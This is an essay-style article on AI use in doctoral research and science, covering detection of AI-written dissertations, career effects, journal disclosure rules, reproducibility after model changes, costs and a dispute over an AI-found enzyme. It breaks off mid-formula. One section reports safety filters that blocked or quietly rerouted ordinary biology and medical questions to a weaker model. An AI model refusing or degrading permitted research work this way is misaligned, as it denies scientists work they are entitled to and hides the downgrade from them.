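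A study of dissertation abstracts found no AI writing before 2023. The share of abstracts containing it was 1.7% in 2023, 18.8% in 2025 and 29.4% in the first five months of 2026, according to *China Science Daily* (2026), which summarises a *Nature* article on the study. The share was highest in mathematics and computer science, at 36%. Students from countries where English is not the main language used AI more, as did students at lower-ranked programmes.

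### A detector that rarely accuses and often misses

Gross and colleagues used Pangram, a commercial detector. Such detectors are trained on examples of human and AI text. They score each new text and label it AI-written if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also mislabels more human text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram was the only tool they tested that could keep the share of mislabeled human texts to 0.5% without losing accuracy.

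In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested the same version of Pangram that Gross and colleagues used. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 abstracts from a leading journal, all published years before ChatGPT. They also had 23 language models rewrite 400 abstracts each. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

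Vocabulary seems to explain much of this. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors and found that they usually recognised a new model's text if the model favoured the same words as the models in the training examples. Detection rates fell sharply when a company's new model had a very different vocabulary. For example, a detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of rewrites by the newer Muse-Glimmer.

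The 29% is therefore probably too low. If false accusations are rare enough to ignore, then

true share = flagged share ÷ (1 − share of AI texts missed)

If the students' models were as easy to detect as GPT-5, the true share for 2026 would be about 31%. If Pangram missed 34%, roughly its average over the 23 models, the true share would be about 45%. Muse-Glimmer's rate can't apply, because that model came out in August, after the last of these dissertations. The average is crude, since nobody knows which models the students used, and Nakajima and Mizuno left out Claude.

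Pangram found no AI text in the 2019 dissertations, including those by foreign students, so it does not seem to mistake their English for a machine's, as some detectors have done. Not every detector passes that test. *Increase in AI-generated text in higher education dissertations from 2020 to 2025*, a study of 40 dissertations that used a different method, put the share of AI text at 2.3% in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Comparisons between fields are less reliable, because Pangram missed 45% of the rewritten abstracts in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. A field can therefore appear to use less AI than it does because the detector misses more of it there.

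A student might use a chatbot only for the abstract, so Gross and colleagues also ran the detector on a sample of complete dissertations from different fields and years. They concluded that AI writing in the abstract is a good indicator of AI writing in the rest. Checking abstracts is therefore a reasonable way to count dissertations that contain AI writing, though it doesn't establish how much of any particular one a machine wrote.

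What the AI writing means for training is less clear. Pangram labelled 90% of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-generated, but it often gives similar labels to text whose content came from people. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, for instance, the findings were human and only the wording was new. A student who spends five years at the bench and has a chatbot phrase the results may therefore be flagged, while one who hands the whole analysis to an agent and writes it up herself may pass as fully human. Karamanis worries about the second kind of student, whom this method can't detect but who may also be rarer. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) cites an Anthropic survey of 1,260 social scientists from early 2026, in which more than 80% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

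AI writing is less common in philosophy. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the same team, at the request of the philosopher Justin Weinberg, found it in 1.3% of philosophy dissertations from 2024, 7.8% from 2025 and 11.1% of those analysed so far from 2026. In the Netherlands, the broadcaster RTL found chatbot text in nearly 60% of the past year's master's theses, according to Cursor's *RTL* (2026). These counts used different thresholds and in some cases different tools, so they are only roughly comparable.

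### Why AI users leave academic research more often

Gross and colleagues also matched the graduates to their LinkedIn profiles and compared people from the same programme and year, so a weak department or a bad year for hiring can't explain the results. Among graduates who had done their first degree in the US, those whose dissertations contained AI writing were 17% less likely to enter academia and 16% more likely to enter industry, *China Science Daily* reports. For example, if 40% of the other graduates entered academia, about 33% of the AI users did. The link was weaker for graduates who had done their first degree abroad.

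Using AI to write may have weakened these students' training. Gross and colleagues argue that students have to state their ideas exactly when they write, and so often discover faults in their logic or method. A student who delegates the writing would get less of this practice. But a first job is a poor measure of skill, and the students chose whether to use AI. Gross points out that those who plan to leave academia may be more willing to let AI write, since they don't expect anyone to judge them by their dissertations.

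A small difference in habits would be enough to produce this link. Suppose 100 students plan on academia and 100 on industry, and all get the jobs they planned on. If 26 of the first group and 34 of the second have AI write for them, then 43% of the AI users enter academia, compared with 53% of the others. The AI users are 18% less likely to enter academia, even if AI has harmed nobody's skills. This could also explain why the link is weaker for students from abroad, many of whom presumably use AI to improve their English whatever job they want.

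A better study would first record each student's plans and abilities in the first year. A department could then give a random half of the new students a subscription to a good research agent. At the end, examiners who don't know which students had the agent would question everyone, and the students would answer without AI. If universities banned AI writing in different years, researchers could also compare students who graduated before and after each ban and follow their work for a decade. But Gross and colleagues looked for such policies at 146 research universities and found few that mention dissertation research, and students could easily ignore a ban.

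They already disclose very little. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations acknowledge AI use, so even if every acknowledgement came from a flagged dissertation, about five out of six students with AI writing didn't mention it. (Gross and colleagues do mention theirs. Claude Fable 5.1 drafted parts of the paper, which they then revised, and Pangram gave them credits and a discount.)

### More papers, mixed quality

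Publication records offer some evidence of whether AI improves the work of established scientists. The largest study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier.

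These ratios are much too large to be the effect of the tools alone. Scientists who take up a new method early probably have more money, data and ambition than those who don't. The study also covers several eras of AI, so many of its users trained models on their own data long before anyone could delegate a project to an agent. A study in *Science* of scientists who started writing with language models gives an estimate closer to the present tools. The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* puts their gain at a third to a half more papers. Even this estimate counts papers, which language models make easier to produce.

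In the same study, papers with AI text used more complex language on average, according to Bizz Buzz's *When AI writes science, quantity rises but quality slips*. Complex language was associated with a higher chance of publication in papers without AI text, but a lower chance in papers with it. The article attributes this reversal to authors using elaborate prose to cover weak work. Reviewers may also have learned to dislike the style, in which case some sound papers were less likely to be published too. Either way, editors can no longer treat fluent technical prose as a sign of care.

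The 41.3 million papers also suggest that AI narrows what science as a whole studies. Scientists who use AI tend to move into areas that already have plenty of data, where the tools work best, and their papers lead to less follow-on work by others. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links the use of AI to more novel papers as well as more citations. Both findings can be true, because a thousand papers on protein structure may each combine ideas in a new way while soil research is neglected. The link with novelty depended on how scientists used AI. For one kind of novelty, it was particularly strong when they adapted the method to their field instead of simply importing it. Neither result is about agents, and the second study couldn't measure the use of language models for writing or everyday productivity, because this leaves no systematic trace in publication records.

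Another weakness of published papers as evidence is that they leave out failures. A journal's own files include the papers it rejected, and Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used the files of *Organization Science*, a management journal, in *More Versus Better*. According to the journal's *More Versus Better, Part III*, submissions have risen by 42% since ChatGPT came out, mainly because of AI-generated text, and editors reject most of the AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers. More than 30% of the reviews also show some AI involvement.

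The share of submissions with minimal AI has dropped from nearly 100% to around 30%, as Newport notes in *Easy is Overrated*. For every 100 papers the journal used to receive, it now gets about 142, of which only about 43 are mostly human writing. Many people who would once have written their own papers must therefore be using AI, so the change isn't only due to weak papers from newcomers. The submissions also became harder to read, by 1.28 standard deviations on a standard scale, between January 2021 and January 2026. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average paper is now harder to read than about 90% of the papers were five years earlier. This is one journal in one field, but its data include what editors thought of the papers, which is rare.

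### Journals and their disclosure rules

Astronomy journals have the same problem. Ethan Vishniac, editor of the American Astronomical Society's journals, told Sokol that the surge in papers from established astronomers has mostly levelled off, so the growth now comes mainly from outsiders. His editors used to send everyone a personal reply, but some of the messages they receive are now so odd that he suspects agents are writing them. He fears that a flood of poor papers "can strangle the system" and that journals will have to resort to fairly arbitrary gatekeeping. That would hurt outsiders with good work, whom cheap research tools ought to help most.

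In April 2026 a 20-year-old working alone in Chennai, India, wrote in a blog post that a system he had built had conceived, carried out and written up a study of a distant source of radio signals. One of the Society's journals had accepted the paper in March but later rejected it because he had not disclosed the nature of his AI use, according to Sokol's report of the post. If his account is right, the paper passed review as ordinary work. The missing disclosure mattered because reviewers who knew that an agent had done everything could have asked for its logs, and Luo and colleagues found that an auditor with only the paper does little better than guess.

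Authors who follow disclosure rules report something that may count against them. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* describes a study by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu, who found one formal disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use. Authors were no more likely to disclose at journals that require it than at journals with no such policy. Some may think that using AI to fix grammar doesn't count. But as long as so few authors disclose, those who do look unusual, and editors can't tell whether an author supervised an AI agent carefully.

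The alternative is to screen for AI text. Nakajima and Mizuno report that in 2026 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS ran the detector Pangram on every submission to its position-paper track and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, without review. If Pangram flags human-written position papers as rarely as it flags old abstracts, hardly any of those 178 were wrongly flagged. But an author who uses a model the detector doesn't know well can pass, while one who does the same thing with an older model fails. When Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 detectors, one for each model, they caught nearly all the AI rewrites but also flagged the work of one in eight human authors.

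Screening for AI-written text is also a poor way to catch unsound research. An honest biologist who had a chatbot tidy her English may fail, while someone who wrote up an agent's invented data by hand will pass. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026) reports that editors in applied linguistics and writing studies say submissions have doubled or even tripled in a year, and that some authors complete all the requested revisions in a single evening. Editors with this workload will understandably use whatever filter they have.

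### Young mathematicians in September 2026

Three MIT mathematicians, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), thought that too much of the public discussion of AI in mathematics came from famous colleagues with secure jobs, so they surveyed junior ones. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* collects answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, about 85% of them graduate students and the rest postdocs. Most were in the US and worked in pure mathematics.

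One question was whether the probability that respondents would continue in academic mathematics had risen or fallen "over the last couple of months". It had fallen for 186 of the 266 who answered (69.9%). The question doesn't measure how far it fell, so someone who went from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has started applying for jobs outside academia.

The wording doesn't mention AI either, although the question just before it does. Young scientists in the US have had other reasons to reconsider academic careers. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur) surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine in March 2025, shortly after the government began making major changes to science funding. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than said they had thought so six months earlier. They gave both answers on the same day,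 as AAU explains, so the earlier figure relies on memory. In mathematics, the free-text answers leave little doubt that AI was a large part of the reason, but some of the 70% would probably have become more pessimistic anyway.

Brandenberger and two other mathematicians shared the survey through colleagues, department mailing lists and conference group chats, and nobody knows how many people saw it but didn't respond. A random sample of this size would be accurate to within about six percentage points, but this sample wasn't random, and the people who were most upset or most excited may have been the most likely to answer. The mathematicians call the survey an informal temperature check and warn against treating it as rigorous data.

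Opinions may well be more pessimistic now than when the survey ran, from September 17 to October 8. It opened soon after the announcement of an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but almost everyone had answered by October 6, when OpenAI released its hundreds of results, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still more than a month away. Opinions were apparently more positive a little earlier. For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter talked to over 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia in the summer, from prominent professors to incoming students, and was surprised to find many of them optimistic. But this was a different group, and people may also be more cheerful with a reporter than on an anonymous form.

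The written answers are more informative than the percentage. Several respondents worried about money. One imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 worth of tokens and a postdoc at $40,000 a year, and doubted that the administrator would choose the postdoc. Others expected hiring committees to start demanding dozens of papers, or feared a contest between those who can afford the best models and those who can't. The last fear has some basis, since 62% of those who answered a question about subscriptions paid at least part of the cost themselves.

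Some complaints were more personal. A laboratory had agreed to work on a problem in the traditional way and described it to a visiting student, who had an AI prove the result and sent the proof to the head of the laboratory. Another respondent had written up a couple of proofs that AI had found and thought the results were nice and good for the CV, but was "not proud of them". For some, then, the risk is less a lack of jobs than having to do work they don't enjoy. A minority thought demand for mathematicians could rise, because somebody has to keep up with what the machines produce.

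Doctoral students in general have mixed views on AI tools. In 2025, *Nature* surveyed nearly 3,800 of them from 107 countries, only 15% of whom were studying in the US (Nature Portfolio, 2025). According to *AI and the PhD student*, 71% thought it acceptable to use AI tools to support their studies, and 65% worried that AI weakens thinking, research and writing skills, so at least 36% held both opinions.

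### Doctoral places and junior posts

Graduate admissions in physics have fallen markedly in the US. Physics Today's *Undergraduate students grapple with an uncertain future* attributes the fall to changes in science policy, such as funding cuts and withdrawn grants. Vishniac, who calls the situation of young astronomers "nightmarish", also mentions threats to foreign students' visas. Replacing junior researchers with agents would also reduce the number of places. But none of the studies and surveys described here counts the places or jobs that universities gave up because an agent could do the work, so they can't show whether that has begun.

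Falling admissions can't show whether professors are replacing students with agents either, because funding is falling too. A better measure would be the number of students and postdocs per million dollars of grant money. If agents are replacing students, that ratio should fall, and it should fall faster in cosmology, where most of the work happens on a computer, than in field ecology, where people still have to collect data in person. Career intentions are a poor substitute for this measure because people can be wrong about their prospects, although their expectations can come true if enough good students hear that there will be no jobs and don't apply.

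### What supervisors see and ask of students

Some supervisors refuse to work with students who write with AI. *I am no longer chairing defenses or joining committees where students use generative AI for their writing* (2025) offers to edit students' prose instead, and argues that supervisors who are relieved to stop editing will spend the time reading AI text. People object that refusing is unfair to students who are not native speakers of English. The dissertation data partly support this objection, because those students use AI writing more and a ban would hurt them more. But a supervisor who edits their drafts also talks with them about what they meant, which a chatbot usually doesn't do.

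In The Transmitter, a professor describes a meeting where the faculty debated banning AI from thesis proposals and dissertations, although everybody knew they couldn't enforce a ban. By then they had spent three years writing guidelines that kept going out of date. The argument for a ban, which Gross and colleagues also make, was that struggling to put an idea into words is part of understanding it. According to the article, though, there is little direct evidence about what happens to scientists who skip that struggle.

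In a short feature in October, the Chinese national newspaper *Guangming Daily* (2026) asked six researchers whether people's research ability will decay now that they have AI. Their answers differ considerably, mostly because of the work each of them does every day.

Chen Xiaole, a pharmacist at Fujian Medical University, expects AI to change researchers' skills more than erode them. He searches for useful peptides (short chains of amino acids) in natural products, and isolating a single one used to take weeks or months. He describes a Chinese team that used AI to help narrow down several thousand candidates from marine proteins and had to test only 20 in the laboratory. He thinks this frees researchers for work that needs scientific judgement, and that they also become better at directing the tool. Zhang Zhengde, of the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing, agrees. He helped develop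 an agent that interprets neutron measurements, which matched human experts on five materials and worked about five times as fast. To build such systems, he says, people have to turn what they know from experience into explicit rules and constraints. If he is right, automation could preserve the tacit knowledge that people manage to write down, which would otherwise be lost when they retire.

Luo Tao, a hydraulic engineer at Northwest A&F University, is more worried. Many of his students now ask a model to survey the field and suggest a topic before they propose a thesis. The proposals look impressive at first, but on a closer reading their "innovations" are mostly rearrangements of existing work. He says the good questions in his field come from standing on a dam and wondering why a crack has appeared in that particular place. He thinks students will become worse at asking questions, though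 better at answering them, and that the change will be too gradual for anyone to notice.

Miao Dongjing, of China's National Institute of Metrology, thinks researchers will lose their sense of where an error might be before they lose the ability to correct one. Correcting an error follows standard steps, but sensing where one might be depends on long experience. The ecologist who distrusted her stream data had that sense. Miao recommends making checking a fixed stage of the work. Before accepting an answer, he says, a researcher should ask whether she could verify it without AI, and if she couldn't, she should at least check the key data and every reference.

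Ye Tao, who works on combining data from several sensors at the China University of Mining and Technology in Beijing, predicts that researchers will gradually divide into two groups. Those who hand over the question, the method and the interpretation to AI will produce a lot for a while but slowly lose the ability to work alone. Others may think harder than before, because they define the problem and set the test for success themselves, then tell the AI to attack their conclusion. This split resembles the one between Alice and Bob, except that both of Ye's groups use AI heavily. As with the programmers who learned Trio, though, the difference may arise because better researchers choose better habits.

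Chen Xi, of the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, teaches his students a rule similar to Ye's second habit. He maps the connections in the brain of a young zebrafish, which his team cuts into 22,887 slices, photographs and reassembles by computer. Small errors in aligning the slices used to add up and distort the whole picture. The team found the solution before language models were available, when a colleague asked whether they had considered aligning all the slices at once instead of one after another. Chen Xi now uses a model to prompt that kind of question and tells his students never to stop at its first suggestion. They have to ask what assumptions it depends on, where it would fail and whether there is a counterexample, and then go back to the data.

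All six learned the work before the tools arrived, so they can describe what they see in students but can't know how they would have turned out with them. One of the young mathematicians offers some evidence from their own first paper, which came about because an older graduate student needed someone to do simple, tedious calculations for a more general version of an earlier result. The respondent learned a lot of mathematics from the project, and the older student remained a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. The respondent thinks AI could easily do those calculations today, but that supervisors should still give such projects to students.

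## Incidents and comparisons that bear on dependence on private providers

Supervisors can decide which projects to keep for students, but they have much less control over the agents that do the rest, because most run on closed models that a provider can restrict, change or switch off. In 2026 Anthropic did all three, and it also announced a biological finding that closely matched unpublished work by some of its customers.

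### Filters that pass biologists to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it added filters to stop people from using the model to build biological weapons or attack computers. Requests caught by the filters went to an older, less capable Opus model. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, the filters covered biological and chemical research, and in some cases Anthropic did not intend to tell users about the switch. After researchers protested, it agreed to show an alert. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at the company, mocked the filters in a post: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you."

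Anthropic replied that Fable 5 handled 95% of cases without rerouting. But that average includes users who never ask about biology. If one request in ten came from the affected fields, an overall rerouting rate of 5% would mean that half of the requests from those fields went to the weaker model.

Silently switching to a weaker model would have been especially bad for research. Suppose a biologist asks an agent to rank 40 candidate proteins, and a filter sends 12 of them to the weaker model. Some of the differences in her ranking would then come from the models rather than the proteins, and she would have no way of knowing.

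Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, reports that the filters now interrupt harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine 85% less often. Questions about research and development in the life sciences still go to Opus models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by agents, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. The real gap may be wider, because Opus 5 completed any biology tasks that the filters intercepted during Fable 5.1's run.

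Biologists can apply for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with filters designed for professional research. At launch, only a set of US organisations could use it, though Anthropic intended to extend access to other countries in coordination with the US government. Until then, a biologist in Copenhagen could use only the weaker model, even if she was willing to pay more.

On November 30 Anthropic went further. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was pausing the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Laboratories keep the models they already have, so nobody's project stops. But Anthropic's own staff can still use newer models, and Amodei promised only that the company would wait 14 days before using each one for research on AI capabilities. Anthropic also decides when the filters are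 good enough, so scientists planning next year's work can't tell when they will get the next model.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Governments can also cut off access to models. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, citing national security. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (ITPro, *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*). Ordinary users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

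The order named only those two models, so laboratories could go back to an older one. For most projects, 19 days with a weaker agent is a nuisance. It would be much worse for a group in the last week before a grant deadline, or one halfway through an analysis that had to use the same model throughout.

A more selective ban might harm universities more. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American laboratory with a German postdoc and two Indian doctoral students would have had to separate those who could use the agent from those who couldn't. Such checks may become common. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns companies to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of their AI users.

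Fable 5 had also changed when it returned. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic tightened the safeguards and offered the government more early access. According to risk analysts at RANE (2026), Fable 5 would now hand over some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8. Those are the tasks that scientists most often give to agents.

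Switching to another American company might not have helped, because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon has lasted longer. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

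It is unclear how much this affects public laboratories. A laboratory with defence contracts is presumably more exposed than one funded by health grants, but a cautious university might avoid Claude altogether until the courts agree. The majority judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models is a security risk. Scientists have a milder version of the same problem, since their results depend on a model that someone else can alter.

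### Repeating an analysis after the model has changed

Luo and colleagues had to replace the default model in one of the AI research systems they tested because Anthropic had deprecated it. They could still study how such systems behave, but the version they tested was not exactly the one its makers had published.

How much a model's retirement matters depends on what the model did. If an agent wrote a program and the scientist kept it, anyone can rerun the program without the model, so the invented ecologist's temperature trends can still be reproduced. Retirement is a problem when the model's judgement is part of the measurement, because repeating the measurement then requires the model.

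Suppose she also has 3,000 field notes and asks a model to decide from each one whether the logger was in the water. The model classes 600 notes as "dry". Five years later a colleague wants to repeat the study, but the provider has retired that model, and its replacement gives the same answer for only 92% of the notes. The new count of dry notes is still 600 if the 240 disagreements split evenly, but it is 360 or 840 if they all go the same way, which could make the warming trend look quite different. She could have protected the study by keeping the model's answers and classifying 200 random notes herself, so that anyone could test a later model against her classifications.

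Small changes in a model are also hard to detect. Anthropic tried to reproduce the public Terminal-Bench-Science scores of two of its own models. It got 29.0% for Opus 5, where the leaderboard had 30.0%, and 24.7% for Fable 5, where the leaderboard had 21.4%. The standard error of each score is about 4 percentage points, so the standard error of a difference between two scores is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 percentage points

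A gap of 3.3 points could thus easily be due to chance. A laboratory would need roughly 14 times as many test tasks to show that a model had become 3 points worse, and few laboratories would do that much testing on a tool they rent.

Providers also change how customers can use their models. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped letting new accounts edit the earlier part of a conversation and still keep the model's record of its thinking. It did this to hinder distillation, in which somebody trains a rival model on the outputs of a better one. The rule will apply to all customers with future models, and Anthropic expects it to affect a small number of custom integrations. The owner of a scaffold that manages an agent's memory through such edits would have to rewrite it, even if they had never distilled a model.

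### What heavy use costs

Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. For agents, the price of cache reads is often more important. An agent sends its history back to the model at every step, and the provider charges a lower cache-read rate, $0.25 per million tokens, for text the model has already processed. An agent that takes 200 steps with an average history of 100,000 tokens sends back 20 million tokens in total, which costs $5 at the cache-read rate, compared with $200 at the full input price.

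The cache rate, which is the price of rereading text the model has already processed, had been four times as high for Fable 5. Anthropic estimates that the cut reduced a typical bill by 25% and a bill for highly agentic work by up to 45%, which implies that rereading had made up about a third of the typical bill and up to 60% of the agentic one. Research budgets are therefore sensitive to how a provider prices cached text, which most scientists have never heard of.

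Mol (2026), in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, worries that universities will rely on models "at a price that can increase at any time". Prices have recently fallen, so this is more a warning about bargaining power than a forecast. A laboratory can refuse a price rise only if it can switch suppliers or still has people who can do the work. A group that stops training students in routine research work gives up the second option.

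A grant could probably cover a single project that uses a thousand agents, although Mol thinks swarms of that size are out of the public's reach. Anthropic's search for new enzymes used about 950 agents and 215.6 million tokens. If that count covers everything a customer would pay for, the search would cost between $2,156 (all tokens at Fable 5.1's input price) and $10,780 (all at its output price), or less than $2,156 if many of the tokens were cache reads. Permission to use the best model for biology might be harder to get than the money.

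Constant use, though, would cost $528,000 over 220 working days at the median OpenAI researcher's rate of $2,400 a day. That is 13 times the $40,000 for a postdoc in the young mathematician's comparison. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and hardly any university could pay them for this much use.

Anthropic offers scientists discounted subscriptions and gives free credits to projects it considers high-impact. These help, but they let a company influence which science gets done cheaply. Astronomers at the Center for Astrophysics disagreed about the overall effect of AI tools when Sokol sat in on their discussion in April. Some thought the tools were opening science to people who don't speak English, while others thought they were making it dependent on subscriptions to some of the world's wealthiest corporations. Both could be right, since a beginner in Chennai can afford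 a basic subscription, but the cost of running agents all day favours rich institutions.

### An enzyme in two laboratories

Scientists also tell their agents things they haven't told anyone else. This became a public issue in September 2026, when Anthropic confirmed that it had been running a biology laboratory since the spring.

On September 23, Anthropic announced the laboratory's first result in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026). The result concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and are used in many biotechnology tools. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how Claude agents searched 1.9 billion clusters of protein sequences for unusual members of this family. After 21 hours, the top candidates included a group from jumbo phages, very large viruses that infect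 bacteria. The gene for the enzyme sits beside a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. The team named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. But nobody yet knows what ART does for the virus, and Anthropic's team has not shown that the enzyme is active. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing who read the report beforehand, called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

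Anthropic's accounts of Claude's role differ slightly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a blog post that compares them, quotes the announcement as limiting the scientists' involvement to "the initial prompt and the lab work". The technical report describes a search without human intervention, then a second phase in which the scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

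Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had been studying the same enzymes since he came across them in jumbo phages in 2022. The team had published nothing about them, but it regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts and had shared unpublished information with it, according to a New York Times story that The Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

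*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on his team's information. He did not allege deliberate copying, and he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. He told the Spanish newspaper elDiario.es that he would stop using Claude and recommended that others look for alternatives, according to the headline of *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026).

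Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the ART system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The company had acknowledged from the start that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. It claimed that the repeats around the enzyme and the system they form were new findings.

Other biologists questioned how much of a discovery this was. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". Lucas Harrington argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that discovery means working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, adds that the agents had narrowed about 200,000 candidates down to a few. That is useful work, but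 it probably would not have led to a press release if a doctoral student had done it.

### Why outsiders cannot settle the question

Mestre's fear is true only if Anthropic stored his team's conversations and trained a model on them, and this training influenced the search. Mestre has the account settings of everyone on the team, but to check each step he would also need the full training data, the search logs and, ideally, a second model trained without those conversations.

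Anthropic's published rules allow it to train on some conversations, so they don't show whether it did. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company may use conversations from consumer accounts to improve its models if the user allows it. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. When a user clicks the thumbs-up button, Anthropic receives the whole conversation, which it may keep for up to five years and use for training. Commercial accounts have separate terms. Only Anthropic can check its statement that it used no conversations for training.

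The best evidence for the company's version is in the search logs. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude recognised the family by looking directly at its DNA and noticing the unusual repeats, and they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Claude could therefore plausibly have found ART without help. This doesn't rule out an influence from training, because a model with some hint of where to look would also have noticed the repeats. All six people who wrote the report work for Anthropic.

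The match between the two findings is weaker evidence of a leak than it may seem. Bayes' rule gives

odds of a leak after the match = odds before × (chance of a match with a leak ÷ chance of a match without one)

Suppose the odds of a leak were 1 to 20 beforehand, and a leak would have produced a match 90% of the time. If a thorough search of these enzymes had a 50% chance of finding ART without a leak, the match raises the probability of a leak only from about 5% to 8%. If the system was so obscure that an independent search had a 1% chance of finding it, the probability rises to 82%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the dispute depends on how likely an independent search was to find ART. If Shipman is right that many people knew of such systems, the case is closer to the first example, and Mestre's complaint would bear less on whether there was a leak and more on what counts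 as new.

An independent auditor could learn something by searching the training data for the team's private nickname. Finding "jumbotrons" next to these enzymes would show that the data included the team's conversations. Not finding it would prove less, since the useful hint might have survived in other words. Anthropic has experimented with outside access, but on terms it set. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed studies of how people use the model and Anthropic collected the data for them. It also concedes that data on real use is concentrated in a handful of laboratories.

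The conflict of interest exists even if nothing leaked. Anthropic sells a research product, Claude Science, to drug companies and universities, and also has its own drug discovery programme, as R&D World reports. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who heads the company's life sciences work and is one of the six people behind the ART report, defends this as the way to build good tools: "we need to live it along with all of you" (quoted by Majid in *Anthropic launches AI tool to speed up drug discovery*). His argument is reasonable, since scientists often build better instruments than outsiders do, but instrument makers don't usually hold their customers' research notes. A mathematician has made a similar complaint about OpenAI, alleging that its models used his work without credit.

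Researchers have some ways to protect themselves. A dated preprint would have established what the Copenhagen team knew and when, though publishing early also helps human rivals. Researchers can also use commercial accounts or incognito conversations, which Anthropic doesn't use to improve its models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that keeps customers' data in cloud storage they control, while still letting software look for misuse. By default, customers do any human review themselves. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 organisations, including banks and hospitals, and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. Large institutes can also negotiate. The Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute became founding partners in Anthropic's life sciences programme in February (Anthropic, 2026),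 and they presumably have more influence over its terms than a group of four in Copenhagen.

### Running a model of one's own

Mol recommends open-weight models as the long-term answer, though he admits they are still costly to run and less capable. Amazon released the weights of one such model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI.

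Whether that is a good bargain depends on what a failure costs. Let c be the cost of one task with Opus 5.5 and F the cost of finding and repairing a failure. Ergo is cheaper overall if

0.1c + 0.35F < c + 0.15F

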